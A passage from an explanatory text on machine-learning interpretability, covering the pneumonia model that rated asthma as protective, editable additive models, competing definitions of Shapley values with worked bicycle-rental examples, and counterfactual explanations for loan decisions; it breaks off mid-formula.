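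The correction about myxedema comes from the other project, but it is a good example of a design rationale because it identifies a fault in the old advisor and gives the reason for the change. It is also objective in the ordinary sense, because whether myxedema slows the excretion of digitalis does not depend on anyone's purposes. I think Clancey's revision is more persuasive about which reasons are worth recording than about whether they are true. Tetracycline has the same effect on teeth in every hospital, but whether that effect justifies withholding the drug depends on the infection and the available alternatives.

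He also criticized how the MYCIN team had thought about its users. The team had assumed that knowledge passed from experts to the program and from the program to everyone else, and that engineers transcribed it without adding anything. The team had not considered that physicians might already have their own ways of representing what they knew, or that a knowledge base could belong to the people who worked with it. As a young researcher, he had labelled his printout of the rules "What Mycin Knows". By 1993 he thought the label should have described the rules as the team's representations of what three named doctors knew.

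Clancey concluded from this, crediting Etienne Wenger, that no design is a "glass box", one that lets users see how a system works, purely because of how its knowledge is written down. Transparency depends on how well the design fits the way its users already work together. A printed rule may be clear to the physicians who wrote it but opaque to a computer scientist who knows every word in it, as one was to Clancey in April 1975. Later designers have tried to build on what a profession already shares, for instance by attaching clinical guidelines to a model's predictions.

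If Clancey could have started again, he would have taken MYCIN to the medical school before building GUIDON. He would have shown students some cases that the program handled well, then challenged them to find cases in the clinic that it could not handle and to explain why.

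## A pneumonia model that rated asthma as protective

MYCIN's rules came from specialists, so there was usually someone to ask about the reason for a rule. In the mid-1990s, a group centred on Pittsburgh used programs to derive rules from hospital records instead. One rule was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the episode. The rule was true of the records, but a doctor who relied on it might have sent home patients who needed hospital care.

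Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997), in *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, wanted to identify pneumonia patients whom doctors could safely treat at home. They used records of 14,199 adults from 78 American hospitals. About 11 per cent of the patients died. Clinical experts chose 46 inputs, including age, asthma, breathing rate and blood tests. The group built eight kinds of model using 9,847 of the patients and tested them on the other 4,352.

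The test focused on the patients each model predicted would survive, since doctors might send them home. When a model classified about 30 per cent of all patients as survivors, fewer than 1.5 per cent of that group died. The eight models' error rates were within one percentage point of each other.

Caruana and colleagues recall the neural networks as the most accurate models and, on a second set of patients, as far more accurate than logistic regression, a standard statistical method. They measure accuracy by AUC, the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a random patient who had the bad outcome than to a random patient who did not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005) reports 0.863 for the best network and 0.774 for logistic regression. This gap is a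 little misleading, because logistic regression had scored 0.829 with half as many training cases, and the method of selecting its inputs may have caused the drop. A program that learned readable rules scored 0.851, not significantly worse than the network.

The group decided against using the networks on patients. They reasoned that if the rule learner had picked up the asthma pattern, the networks surely had too. They knew how to correct a network for asthma, for example by retraining it without asthma patients, but they worried about similar patterns that nobody had noticed. Pregnant women with pneumonia might also get aggressive treatment, and a network might then rate pregnancy as protective. The group chose logistic regression, where a researcher could change the weight on asthma directly.

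The 2015 account is the main evidence for this story. *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) describes the rule learner and lists asthma among its inputs, but the rules it prints are unsurprising, such as low risk for patients under 23 with enough oxygen in their blood. The 1997 paper doesn't mention the asthma rule either. However, Caruana was on the original team, and he and his colleagues found the pattern again when they trained a new model on the 14,199 patients.

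### A model made of curves

Logistic regression gives each input one weight, so a given increase in the input always changes the score by the same amount. A *generalized additive model* (GAM) gives each input its own curve. Caruana and colleagues added terms for a few pairs of inputs:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \sum_{j} f_j(x_j) + \sum_{(i,j)} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j)$$

Here $p$ is the probability of death, $\beta_0$ is a baseline, $f_j$ is the curve for input $x_j$, and $f_{ij}$ is a term for two inputs together, which can be drawn as a heat map. The training program builds the curves from many small decision trees, then looks for pairs of inputs that help predict what the single curves missed. In the pneumonia model it kept 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs, making 56 terms in all. It also shifts each term so that its average over the training patients is zero, so deleting a term does not bias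 the predictions overall.

The model then makes a prediction by adding the terms to a baseline of about −2.2, which corresponds to a 10 per cent risk of death. Being 86 years old adds 0.35, and a fever above 41.5°C adds about 1. If the other terms contribute nothing, the total is −0.85, or a risk of 30 per cent. The paper shows the asthma term only as a graph, on which having asthma lowers the score. If asthma lowered the score by 0.3, a figure invented for this example, the same patient's risk would fall to 24 per cent.

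Such a model computes its predictions from the curves, so the curves are guaranteed to explain it faithfully and no post-hoc method is needed. In this case, using a readable model did not reduce accuracy. The GAM with pairs had an AUC of 0.858 on the test patients, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 and 0.849 for two less readable methods based on many decision trees.

### Three claims about asthma

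It is easy to slide between three claims when looking at the asthma graph:

1. The model lowers its estimate of the risk when a patient has asthma.
2. Under the care that these hospitals gave, having asthma predicted survival.
3. Asthma makes untreated pneumonia less dangerous.

The graph establishes the claim about the model. The claim about survival under existing care is also well supported, since the same pattern appeared with several methods. But the graph is misleading for a doctor who is thinking of sending a patient home, because that doctor needs to know how dangerous the illness is without hospital care. Caruana and colleagues explain that hospitals usually admitted pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that they died less often than those without asthma.

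The following counts are invented. Suppose that the patients in each column are equally ill apart from their asthma.

| Deaths (invented) | Intensive care | Ordinary ward | No treatment | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With asthma | 45 of 900 (5%) | 12 of 80 (15%) | 8 of 20 (40%) | 65 of 1,000 (6.5%) |
| Without asthma | 20 of 500 (4%) | 900 of 9,000 (10%) | 100 of 500 (20%) | 1,020 of 10,000 (10.2%) |

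Asthma patients do worse at every level of care, and without treatment they die twice as often as others. They do better overall because nine in ten of them get intensive care. A causal graph would show two routes from asthma to the outcome, a direct one that makes death more likely and one through intensive care that makes it less likely. The real model had no input for treatment, so it could learn only from the equivalent of the last column. Testing it on more patients would not have exposed the problem, because those patients had received the same kind of care and the asthma term would have helped predict who survived.

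In 1997, Cooper and colleagues stated their central assumption that a patient with a very low chance of dying when treated in hospital would also have a very low chance of dying at home. They had to assume this because all their patients were inpatients. Randomly assigning patients to home or hospital would have provided the ideal data, but they considered it unethical. The second data set included people treated at home, but this solved only part of the problem. The best network would have sent 394 of the 686 test patients home, but 132 of those had been treated in hospital, so nobody knows what would have happened to them at home.

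The intensive care explanation is less certain than its frequent retelling suggests. Caruana and colleagues do not report how many of the asthma patients went to intensive care. Wang, Kale and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability, Then What?*, write only that researchers "suspect" earlier care was the reason. Another possible explanation is that doctors admit people with asthma for mild pneumonia that they would otherwise treat at home, so the asthma patients in the records may have been less ill from the start. Under any of these explanations, it would be wrong to send someone home because of the low death rate. But if asthma medicines protected against pneumonia, the graph could look the same, and it would be partly right to read asthma as a sign of lower risk. Choosing between these explanations requires knowing how hospitals admit and treat asthma patients, which was not among the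 model's 46 inputs.

The readable model still had an advantage. Anyone could have found the asthma pattern by counting deaths, but only if they had thought to check asthma. The GAM displays a graph for every input, and two more graphs looked wrong. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk, which the original project had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspect the same cause and recommend further investigation before anyone changes those terms.

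### Editing the curves

Caruana and colleagues suggest that an expert could either delete the asthma term or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk. Deleting it treats asthma as making no difference, which is safer than the original but probably still too optimistic. Redrawing it requires a number for the increase, which the expert can't get from the data. Similarly, the developer of Swartout's digitalis program had to provide the size of each dose reduction.

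Other inputs may also reflect part of the pattern. Wheezing, for example, is a separate input, and people with asthma often wheeze. Caruana and colleagues warn that removing an input and retraining the model will change the curves for related inputs. They do not report how a repaired pneumonia model performed.

Wang and colleagues built a tool called GAM Changer that lets physicians edit curves without writing code. A user can select part of a curve and flatten it, smooth it or force it to keep rising. The tool immediately recalculates the model's accuracy, including for subgroups, and shows which kinds of patient the edit affects most. It keeps a history in which users can record their reasons and undo changes.

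In one example, a physician edited a model trained on data from 26,564 children to predict who should receive treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The predicted risk dipped for temperatures between 103 and 104°F. The team suspected that doctors were waiting to see whether fever medicine worked, so sepsis treatment came too late to be counted. The physician flattened the dip so that the model would not make these children seem healthier than they were. The physician also removed a peak at 96°F, because there is no physiological reason for that temperature to be more dangerous than 95°F.

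This model predicted whether a child *had received* treatment for sepsis. Its curves therefore described doctors' past decisions as well as children's illnesses, so a good match with the data was not necessarily what the physician wanted. Wang and colleagues also tested the tool with seven data scientists, who found it easy to use, but this test did not show whether edited models lead to better care. An earlier paper on the tool, *GAM Changer* (2021), acknowledges that people could make harmful edits and calls for research on how to audit and regulate editing.

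The approach has since spread beyond medicine, mostly through a type of GAM called the explainable boosting machine. *Knowledge-Guided Machine Learning* (2025) uses one to find clouds that push up through the top of a thunderstorm in satellite images. An editor can change which combinations of image features count as a detection, a finer adjustment than linear regression allows. *Domain-informed explainable boosting machines for trustworthy lateral spread predictions* (2026) uses the same type of model to predict how the ground spreads sideways in earthquakes. *Value-oriented policy distillation for interpretable wind farm power control* (2026) proposes first training a full model for accuracy, then pruning or extending it on expert advice, even if this makes it less accurate.

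A model with lower test accuracy is worse if the test data reflect the conditions in which people will use it. But in the pneumonia case, the test patients had already received the care that the model was supposed to help allocate, so a correct repair could lower its test accuracy.

### When the error looks plausible

The asthma term attracted attention because it lowered the predicted risk, when physicians would expect asthma to raise it. Suppose that heart failure makes untreated pneumonia three times as deadly, but that hospitals watch these patients so closely that their death rate is only a fifth higher than that of other patients. The model's term for heart failure would then raise the predicted risk, as physicians would expect, so nobody would object. But the model would still badly understate the danger of sending such a patient home. Physicians reviewing a graph can usually tell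 whether a condition should raise or lower the risk, but they are much less likely to know by how much.

Experts can also find a reason for almost any shape in a risk curve. In the sepsis model, risk was lowest for children who took about five fewer breaths a minute than normal for their age. Wang and colleagues consider this realistic because healthy adults breathe more slowly than the official normal range suggests. They may be right, but the patients were children, and the model had already adjusted for age. Caruana and colleagues are more careful about a small jump in pneumonia risk at age 67. They suggest retirement might have changed people's activity or health insurance, but also list overfitting and the influence of other variables as possible causes.

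An expert's objection can be mistaken too. *Expert-Augmented Machine Learning* (2019) compared clinicians' estimates of risk for program-defined groups of intensive-care patients with actual deaths. The clinicians appeared to overestimate the danger of being over 80. Editing the model to match their estimates would have made it worse at predicting deaths in intensive care. But hospitals may not admit the frailest people over 80 to intensive care, so the clinicians could be right about old people in general. The same study found that among patients with very low scores on a coma scale, 19 per cent of those with a breathing tube died, compared with 28 per cent of those without one. The tube may have saved lives, or staff may have withheld it from patients they did not expect to survive.

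Experts sometimes raise no objection to a model's terms because they have not examined them. Caruana and colleagues also built a model with more than 4,000 terms to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. They admit that experts cannot carefully examine that many terms and suggest sorting them by importance. But a term that matters little on average may strongly affect the predictions for a few patients.

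Some checks can work even when no expert suspects a problem. Researchers can record each patient's treatment and compare similar patients who received different care, as Cooper and colleagues planned to do. They also proposed a trial in which only some clinicians would see the model's predictions. In 2005 they cited a similar trial with 1,743 pneumonia patients, in which giving clinicians a mortality model's output reduced the use of hospital resources without harming patients' well-being. A trial can reveal harm from a faulty term that every reviewer found reasonable, but the average result could hide harm to a small group, such as people with asthma, unless researchers report that group separately.

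## Dividing credit between related inputs: a bicycle-rental forecast

Unlike the pneumonia model, many models have no separate terms to read off, so a post-hoc method has to divide the credit among the inputs. This is hard when the inputs are correlated. Suppose a model uses the date and the weather to forecast how many bicycles people in a city will rent, and on a warm July day it forecasts more rentals than usual. The credit could go to the temperature or to the season, since July days are usually warm. The right division depends on what the person asking wants to know, so inspecting the model more closely cannot settle it.

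### The Shapley value and the choice it leaves open

In 1953 the game theorist Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide a team's earnings among its players. The players join one at a time, and each gets credit for the amount by which the earnings rise when he joins. Since this amount depends on who is already there, Shapley averaged it over every possible order of joining. For a model with a set $N$ of $n$ inputs, the credit for input $i$ is

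$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

Here $S$ is a group of inputs that joined before $i$, and $v(S)$ is the model's prediction when only those inputs are known. The fraction is the proportion of all orders in which exactly the inputs in $S$ come before $i$. This is the only rule that meets four conditions: the credits add up to the difference between this prediction and the average prediction; an input that never changes $v$ gets no credit; two inputs that always change $v$ equally get equal credit; and the credits for a weighted sum of two models are the same weighted sum of the two models' credits.

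The conditions do not say how to compute $v(S)$. A model that expects a date and a temperature cannot run on a date alone, so the program has to fill in the temperature. There are three common ways to do it:

- *Marginal* values take the missing inputs from other days picked at random, whatever the known inputs are: $v(S) = \mathbb{E}[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})]$, where $\bar S$ stands for the inputs outside $S$.
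- *Conditional* values take them from days that match today on the known inputs: $v(S) = \mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S]$.
- *Causal* values imagine that someone sets the known inputs to today's values in the world, and fill in whatever would follow: $v(S) = \mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S)]$.

The *do* notation comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Setting a variable changes its effects but not its causes, so the program needs a causal graph to compute causal values. Heskes, Claassen and colleagues proposed this version in *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) and tested it on bicycle rentals.

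### The same forecast divided in several ways

A very small model can show the difference. It takes two inputs, temperature ($X_1$) and season ($X_2$, a number that is high in summer), but forecasts rentals from temperature alone, so $f = X_1$. The inputs are jointly normal, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and have a correlation of 0.8. Both equal 1 today, so today's forecast is 1. The average forecast is 0, which leaves one point of credit to divide between the inputs.

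With two inputs there are only two orders of joining, and the formula becomes

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12\bigl[v(\{1\}) - v(\emptyset)\bigr] + \tfrac12\bigl[v(\{1,2\}) - v(\{2\})\bigr],$$

with the indices swapped for $\phi_2$. Whichever method fills in the missing inputs, $v(\emptyset) = 0$, because that is the average forecast, and $v(\{1\}) = v(\{1,2\}) = 1$, because the model reads only the temperature. The methods differ only over $v(\{2\})$, the forecast when the season is known and the temperature is not.

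| Method | $v(\{2\})$ | Credit for temperature | Credit for season |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0 | ½(1 − 0) + ½(1 − 0) = 1 | ½(0 − 0) + ½(1 − 1) = 0 |
| Conditional | 0.8 | ½(1 − 0) + ½(1 − 0.8) = 0.6 | ½(0.8 − 0) + ½(1 − 1) = 0.4 |
| Causal, if season causes temperature | 0.8 | ½(1 − 0) + ½(1 − 0.8) = 0.6 | ½(0.8 − 0) + ½(1 − 1) = 0.4 |
| Causal, if temperature causes season | 0 | ½(1 − 0) + ½(1 − 0) = 1 | ½(0 − 0) + ½(1 − 1) = 0 |
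| Asymmetric, season always first | 0.8 | 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 | 0.8 − 0 = 0.8 |

The marginal method draws a temperature from any day of the year, and its average is 0. Its values show an engineer which of the program's inputs moved the output.

The conditional method draws a temperature from days at the same point in the season, and with a correlation of 0.8 the average temperature drawn is 0.8. The method's values measure how much someone could learn about the forecast from each input. They could learn a good deal from the season, even though the model ignores it.

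Causal values measure how much the forecast would change if someone intervened in the world to produce each input value. If season causes temperature, setting the season to summer warms the air, and the credits match the conditional ones, but only because this model does not use the season. If it did, conditional values would give temperature extra credit for indicating the season, while causal values would not, because warming the air does not change the season.

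Temperature does not cause the season, but a realistic case has the same structure as the reversed arrow. Heskes and colleagues describe a forecast of hotel occupancy that depends on the season but not on the temperature. The model uses only the cause, so the effect, temperature, gets no credit.

The last row of the table follows Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019). *Asymmetric Shapley values* drops the requirement of equal treatment and keeps only the orders in which known causes join before their effects. The season then gets 0.8 for moving the forecast away from the yearly average, and the temperature gets 0.2 because today is a little warmer than usual for the season.

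The choice matters more on an unusual day. Suppose the temperature is again 1 but the season is −1, a warm day in winter. The marginal credits are still 1 for temperature and 0 for season. The causal credits are 1.4 and −0.4, and the asymmetric credits are 1.8 and −0.8. The forecast is the same as before, but by the causal and asymmetric accounts it is high despite the season.

### Two days at 13 degrees

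Heskes and colleagues used rental records from Washington, D.C., for 2011 and 2012. They trained a model made of many decision trees on a random 80 per cent of the data and explained its predictions for the rest. The model had seven inputs: the number of days since January 2011, the cosine and sine of the time of year, the temperature, the "feels like" temperature, the wind speed and the humidity.

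Instead of drawing a complete causal graph, they put the inputs into three ordered groups: long-term trend, season and weather. Season could therefore affect weather, but not the reverse. They assumed that a common cause explained any link between the two seasonal numbers. Because they had no good account of how the weather variables affect one another, they treated the influence as mutual. They also assumed that the inputs were jointly normal.

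Across the test days, marginal values attributed the forecasts almost entirely to temperature. Causal values gave the season much more of the credit for high rentals in summer and low rentals in winter. The clearest comparison is between 10 October 2012, when it was 13°C and the model predicted 6,117 rentals, and 3 December, when it was 13.27°C and the model predicted 6,241. The marginal explanations for the two days were nearly identical and gave temperature almost all the credit. The asymmetric explanations gave most of the credit to the season. The causal explanations divided it between temperature and season, and differed between the two days.

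Heskes and colleagues defend this result with a theory from psychology that people explain an event by contrasting it with a more normal alternative, and that what counts as normal depends on the context. For example, thirteen degrees is cool for October but mild for December. The contrast class plays the same role in van Fraassen's account of why-questions, and it raises a doubt about which of the values is best. In the small example, temperature's asymmetric credit of 0.2 comes from a clear contrast with a usual day at that time of year. Its causal credit of 0.6 is the average of that 0.2 and the 1 it gets when the contrast is with an average day of the whole year. It is hard to think of anyone who would want this average. Heskes and colleagues reply that people may judge causes by sampling several scenarios, though they accept that the asymmetric version may be preferable when there is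 a clear order in time. They tested neither version on users but called for studies to do so.

Their assumptions also create some impossible inputs. The cosine and sine identify a date only as a pair. The method attributes the link between them to a common cause, so it can fix the cosine at today's value and draw the sine without regard to it. The resulting pair usually matches no date. A more careful description of the season would treat the two numbers as one input.

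### True to the model or true to the data

Marginal values became the usual choice partly by accident. Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee, whose SHAP software made Shapley values popular from 2017, defined $v(S)$ as a conditional expectation, but the method they suggested for estimating it computes the much simpler marginal version, as Jullum, Olsen and colleagues (2025) point out in *shapr*. Jullum and colleagues also find that almost all later packages compute only marginal values. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) adds that recent releases of a widely used version of SHAP for tree models compute marginal values by default. An analyst can therefore publish a chart of marginal values without having chosen them over conditional ones.

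Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that the accident produced the right answer. They distinguish an object's real features from the numbers entered into a program. The numbers cause the output, and changing one leaves the others as they were, so values for the missing inputs should be drawn from their ordinary distribution. For this reason many writers call marginal values "interventional". This intervention changes the program's inputs, whereas Heskes and colleagues mean an intervention on the weather itself.

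Janzing and colleagues' main example has two binary inputs that are always equal and a model that uses only one of them. When both inputs are 1, the conditional method gives each a credit of ¼, even though the model ignores one of them. They also ran experiments on linear models, where marginal values came closer to the true contributions. But they defined a true contribution as an input's weight times its distance from its mean, which is what the marginal value equals in a linear model, so the experiments could hardly have favoured conditional values.

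The best argument against marginal values is that splicing two records together produces inputs that cannot occur, like the mismatched creatinine and filtration rate in the kidney example. Frye and colleagues observe in their paper on asymmetric values that, with census data, the program may combine "never married" from one person with "husband" from another. With the bicycle data, it will combine a date in December with a temperature from July. No training example resembles these records, so training has not constrained the model's outputs for them, but those outputs still go into the average. This did no harm in the small linear example because the model follows the same straight line everywhere. A large neural network or a collection of decision trees may behave very differently outside its training data.

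Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, measured how often this leads to a wrong explanation. They generated 10,000 artificial records with twenty inputs each. In 99 per cent of the records, all twenty readings clustered around the same value, either 0 or 1. In the others, the first five clustered around the opposite value from the rest. A program picked out these outliers perfectly, so a correct explanation should give the five largest credits to the first five inputs. Marginal values failed to do so for a quarter of the outliers when the readings had very little noise, and for two-thirds at the highest noise level. They failed because splicing readings from different records produced new outliers. Conditional values failed far less often. Marginal values can also hide a model's dependence on a sensitive input such as sex, since a developer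 can rewrite the model to recover that information from other inputs.

This test was ideal for the conditional method because Frye and colleagues knew the exact distribution of their artificial data. In practice, analysts have to estimate how the inputs depend on one another, and a poor estimate will distort the credits. *shapr* offers many ways to make this estimate, and *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) tries general-purpose models for tabular data for this purpose.

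Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, conclude that the choice depends on the application. In one example, using a model that predicts whether a borrower will default, they ranked each applicant's inputs by credit and set up to ten of them, one after another, to the average. The predicted risk fell much faster with the marginal ranking, because the conditional ranking gave credit to inputs that the model hardly used. This is good evidence about the model, but a real applicant who changes one circumstance may also change others, so advising her requires a causal model of her options.

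For the opposite case, Chen and colleagues took measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. Their model kept only a few genes from each correlated group. Conditional values spread the credit across each group and recovered more of the 40 than marginal values did. A biologist choosing genes for further tests would want this, since she cares about the disease, not which gene the model happened to keep. However, marginal values did about as well when the team trained a different linear model that spreads its weights across correlated genes. That took seconds, while preparing the conditional calculation took six hours on a laptop.

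Conditional values are "true to the data" only in the sense that they follow correlations, whatever produced them. With the pneumonia records, they would still make asthma look protective. A biologist who wants to identify causes needs either an experiment or a causal graph.

### When nobody knows the graph

A causal graph is often harder to establish than the one for seasons and temperatures. Heskes and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts how long people sleep from whether they have sleep apnoea (pauses in breathing during sleep), and ignores obesity. Obesity and apnoea are correlated. If each makes the other worse, and the correlation is 0.8 as in the small example, obesity gets 0.4 of the credit. If a shared genetic predisposition produces both, obesity gets none. The model and the data are the same in both cases, so sleep researchers who disagree about why obesity and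 apnoea are correlated will also disagree about the explanation.

*Causal SHAP* (2025) tries to avoid this by learning the graph from data. Its algorithm starts with a line between every pair of inputs, removes the lines between inputs that are independent once others are known, and gives the remaining lines a direction where it can. This may help when there are many variables. With only two correlated variables, the data fit an arrow in either direction, or a common cause, equally well. For bicycle rentals, the knowledge that weather does not affect the date rules out the wrong graph.

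A partial graph may be enough. In their paper on asymmetric values, Frye and colleagues explained a neural network that predicts from census data whether someone earns more than $50,000. They assumed only that age, sex, race and native country come before the other eight inputs, such as education, occupation and marital status. Sex received fairly little credit under the ordinary conditional method but the most of any input under the asymmetric one, because it affects or predicts many of the later inputs. *Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (2026) used the same kind of census data and found that the credits changed again when a more detailed graph replaced a coarse ordering like this one. It describes such a graph as "a modeling input rather than an observed ground truth".

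The harm done by a wrong graph depends on the mistake. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026), which presents another attribution method that follows causal paths, tested this by corrupting 25, 50 or 75 per cent of the arrows in artificial data and in a simulated gene network. Removing or reversing true arrows made the attributions worse, while adding false ones mostly did not. In the small example, the season's credit likewise drops from 0.4 to 0 if the arrow to temperature is missing or reversed.

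Asymmetric values are an exception to the finding about false arrows. Heskes and colleagues consider a model that outputs 1 when exactly one of two independent yes-or-no inputs is 1. Each input gets a credit of ¼ for that output. Adding an arrow of zero strength between the inputs leaves the causal credits unchanged but changes the asymmetric ones to 0 and ½. *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (2025) also warns that its own causal method is sensitive to errors in the graph. When experts disagree, the analyst can at least compute the credits under each plausible graph. For obesity and sleep, the analyst should then report a range from 0 to 0.4.

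### Credit for an input the model never reads

Even with the right graph, a causal attribution gives the season 0.4 in a model that ignores it. An engineer who sees this may look for a seasonal effect in the code and find none, or expect the forecast to get worse without the season, when removing it would change nothing. *MinShap* (2026) makes a similar point about choosing inputs: an input that adds no information once the others are known can still have a positive Shapley value. Chen and colleagues also found that conditional values gave credit to body mass index in a model of five-year mortality trained without it, because it is correlated with waist circumference and other inputs. They point out that an auditor could use this to find out whether a model depends indirectly on a trait that its makers left out.

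Heskes and colleagues offer a partial remedy by splitting each credit into a direct and an indirect part. In the small example, all of temperature's 0.6 is direct and all of the season's 0.4 is indirect, through temperature. If a chart shows both parts, the engineer can see that the model did not use the season, and the planner can see that the season still matters. If the chart shows only the total, adding causal knowledge makes it easier to misread as an account of the model. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls the definition of $v(S)$ "often the most consequential modelling choice" in this kind of explanation, which is a good reason to print the definition beside the chart.

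There is an opposite problem when the model predicts a cause from its effects, as in diagnosis. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, imagine a patient who eats breakfast before a blood test for diabetes. The glucose reading is

$$G = 85 + 0.4\,C + 40\,Y + U,$$

where $C$ is the carbohydrate in the breakfast, $Y$ is 1 if the patient has diabetes and 0 if not, and $U$ is random noise. By their formula, a reading of 133 after an average breakfast, with $C = 60$, makes the chance of diabetes about even. After a breakfast of 100 the same reading makes it less than 1 per cent, because the food accounts for the glucose. Shapley values therefore show carbohydrates lowering the estimate, and a reader could conclude that a large breakfast protects against diabetes. Martin and Haufe report that the causal values of Heskes and colleagues have the same fault here.

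Their solution is to intervene on the other inputs while only observing the one whose credit they are computing. If someone sets the glucose reading by hand, neither the reading nor the breakfast carries any information about the patient. Carbohydrates then get zero credit, and glucose gets the credit for what they reveal about the reading. The method needs a known causal graph, which Martin and Haufe say will often require experts. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) also treats credit for an input like carbohydrates as a false positive, and offers a method that reduces it without a causal graph.

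It is a false positive only for someone asking about the disease. A good diagnostic model does use breakfast size, and lowers its estimate when the breakfast was large. An engineer who took the zero as a description of how the model works might remove the breakfast question from the form. The model would then give every patient with a reading of 133 the same estimate, whatever they had eaten.

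## A refused loan and the changes that would reverse it

Someone refused a loan usually wants to know what she could change to get approved. A feature attribution may show that her savings counted against her, but not how much more she would need to save or whether a higher salary would do instead. A counterfactual explanation gives her a figure that would reverse the decision. That figure can be correct for the bank's model and still be poor advice, because the model has no information about what she can change or what else would change as a result.

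### The nearest input that changes the decision

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed a way to account for automated decisions without disclosing the model. In their example, an applicant with an income of £30,000 learns that she would have got the loan with £45,000. By their definition, a counterfactual explanation gives the values that some inputs had, and other values for which the model would have returned a different score *if everything else had stayed the same*. Many such statements are true of any decision, so they look for the one that alters the applicant's record least. A program finds it by solving

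$$\arg\min_{x'}\,\max_{\lambda}\;\lambda\,\bigl(f(x')-y'\bigr)^2 + d(x,x').$$

Here $x$ is the applicant's record, $x'$ is an altered version of it, $f$ is the model and $y'$ is the score she needs. The squared term penalises missing that score, and $d$ penalises moving far from the original record. The program keeps raising the weight $\lambda$ until $x'$ scores close enough to $y'$. For the distance, Wachter and colleagues suggest

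$$d(x,x')=\sum_k \frac{|x_k-x'_k|}{\mathrm{MAD}_k},$$

where $\mathrm{MAD}_k$ is the median absolute deviation of input $k$, a measure of how much it varies in the data. Dividing by it puts salaries and years of employment on one scale. Adding up absolute differences, and not their squares, tends to leave most inputs unchanged, which keeps the explanation short.

This problem does not specify which inputs a person can change. Wachter and colleagues tried the method on a small neural network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam score. According to one explanation, a student would have had an average predicted grade if her exam score had been 33.5 instead of 28 and she had been white.

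The explanation about race is useless as advice, but it is good evidence for a student who wants to contest the prediction, since it shows that the network used her race. An explanation that doesn't mention race does not show that the network ignored it. None of the white students' final explanations involved a change of race, although they came from the same network. Restricting the search to changes a person can make can therefore remove evidence that race was used. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, warn that pointing people to the easiest changes may hide that a decision depended largely on race, and leave them believing that they controlled the outcome. A lender could run the search twice, once for advice and once without restrictions to check for discrimination, though even the unrestricted search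 can miss it.

Wachter and colleagues deliberately left out causal models. They wanted people to be able to check their records for mistakes, and a mistake in one entry does not alter the others. If a clerk typed $75,000 for a salary of $100,000, correcting the entry doesn't change the recorded savings. They also thought it extremely difficult to build an accurate causal model and explain it to the public. Holding everything else constant is sensible for checking a record, but not for planning changes to one's life, where changing one thing can change others.

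### A raise that also increases savings

*Algorithmic Recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera, 2020) illustrates the gap between the two uses with a loan example. Algorithmic recourse is the study of how people can reverse an unfavourable decision by a program. A bank grants a loan if the applicant's salary plus five times her savings comes to at least $225,000. The applicant earns $75,000 and has saved $25,000, so her score is $200,000. If her savings stay the same, her salary has to reach $100,000 for her to get the loan.

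Karimi and colleagues then assume that people who are looking for a home save 30 per cent of their salary:

$$\text{savings} = 0.3 \times \text{salary} + U.$$

$U$ is the part of a person's savings that does not depend on her salary. For this applicant it is 25,000 − 22,500 = $2,500. Each extra dollar of salary now adds 1 + 5 × 0.3 = 2.5 dollars to her score. Her score is $25,000 short, so a raise of $10,000 is enough.

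| Change | Salary | Savings | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $75,000 | $25,000 | $200,000 |
| Higher salary, savings held fixed | $100,000 | $25,000 | $225,000 |
| Higher savings only | $75,000 | $30,000 | $225,000 |
| Higher salary, savings follow | $85,000 | $28,000 | $225,000 |

The causal knowledge has made the explanation easier to misread but no less faithful, since anyone can check the last row against the bank's rule. Someone told only that $85,000 would have been enough may assume that the applicant's savings could stay at $25,000, which would give a score of $210,000 and another refusal. *Causal Explanations and XAI* (2022) deals with what appears to be the same example by listing, alongside the $85,000 figure, what stays fixed and what can change.

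Ignoring the causal link made the advice too demanding here, but it can also make advice fail. Karimi and colleagues describe farmers who learn that a higher rice paddy would improve their predicted yield. If every 100 metres of altitude lowers the temperature by a degree, moving higher may leave the prediction unchanged. Karimi and colleagues prove that making the changes in a counterfactual generally produces the record it describes only if the changed inputs do not affect the others.

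The loan example leaves out time. Someone who saved 30 per cent of a $75,000 salary would put aside $22,500 a year, and would have the missing $5,000 in under three months without a raise. The equation more plausibly describes how savings differ between people on different salaries than how one person's savings grow.

### Searching over actions

In the causal version of the problem, the program searches for the cheapest action instead of the nearest record:

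$$A^* \in \arg\min_{A\in\mathcal F}\ \mathrm{cost}(A;x)\quad\text{subject to}\quad h(x_A)\neq h(x),\quad x_A = S_A\bigl(S^{-1}(x)\bigr),\quad x_A\in\mathcal P.$$

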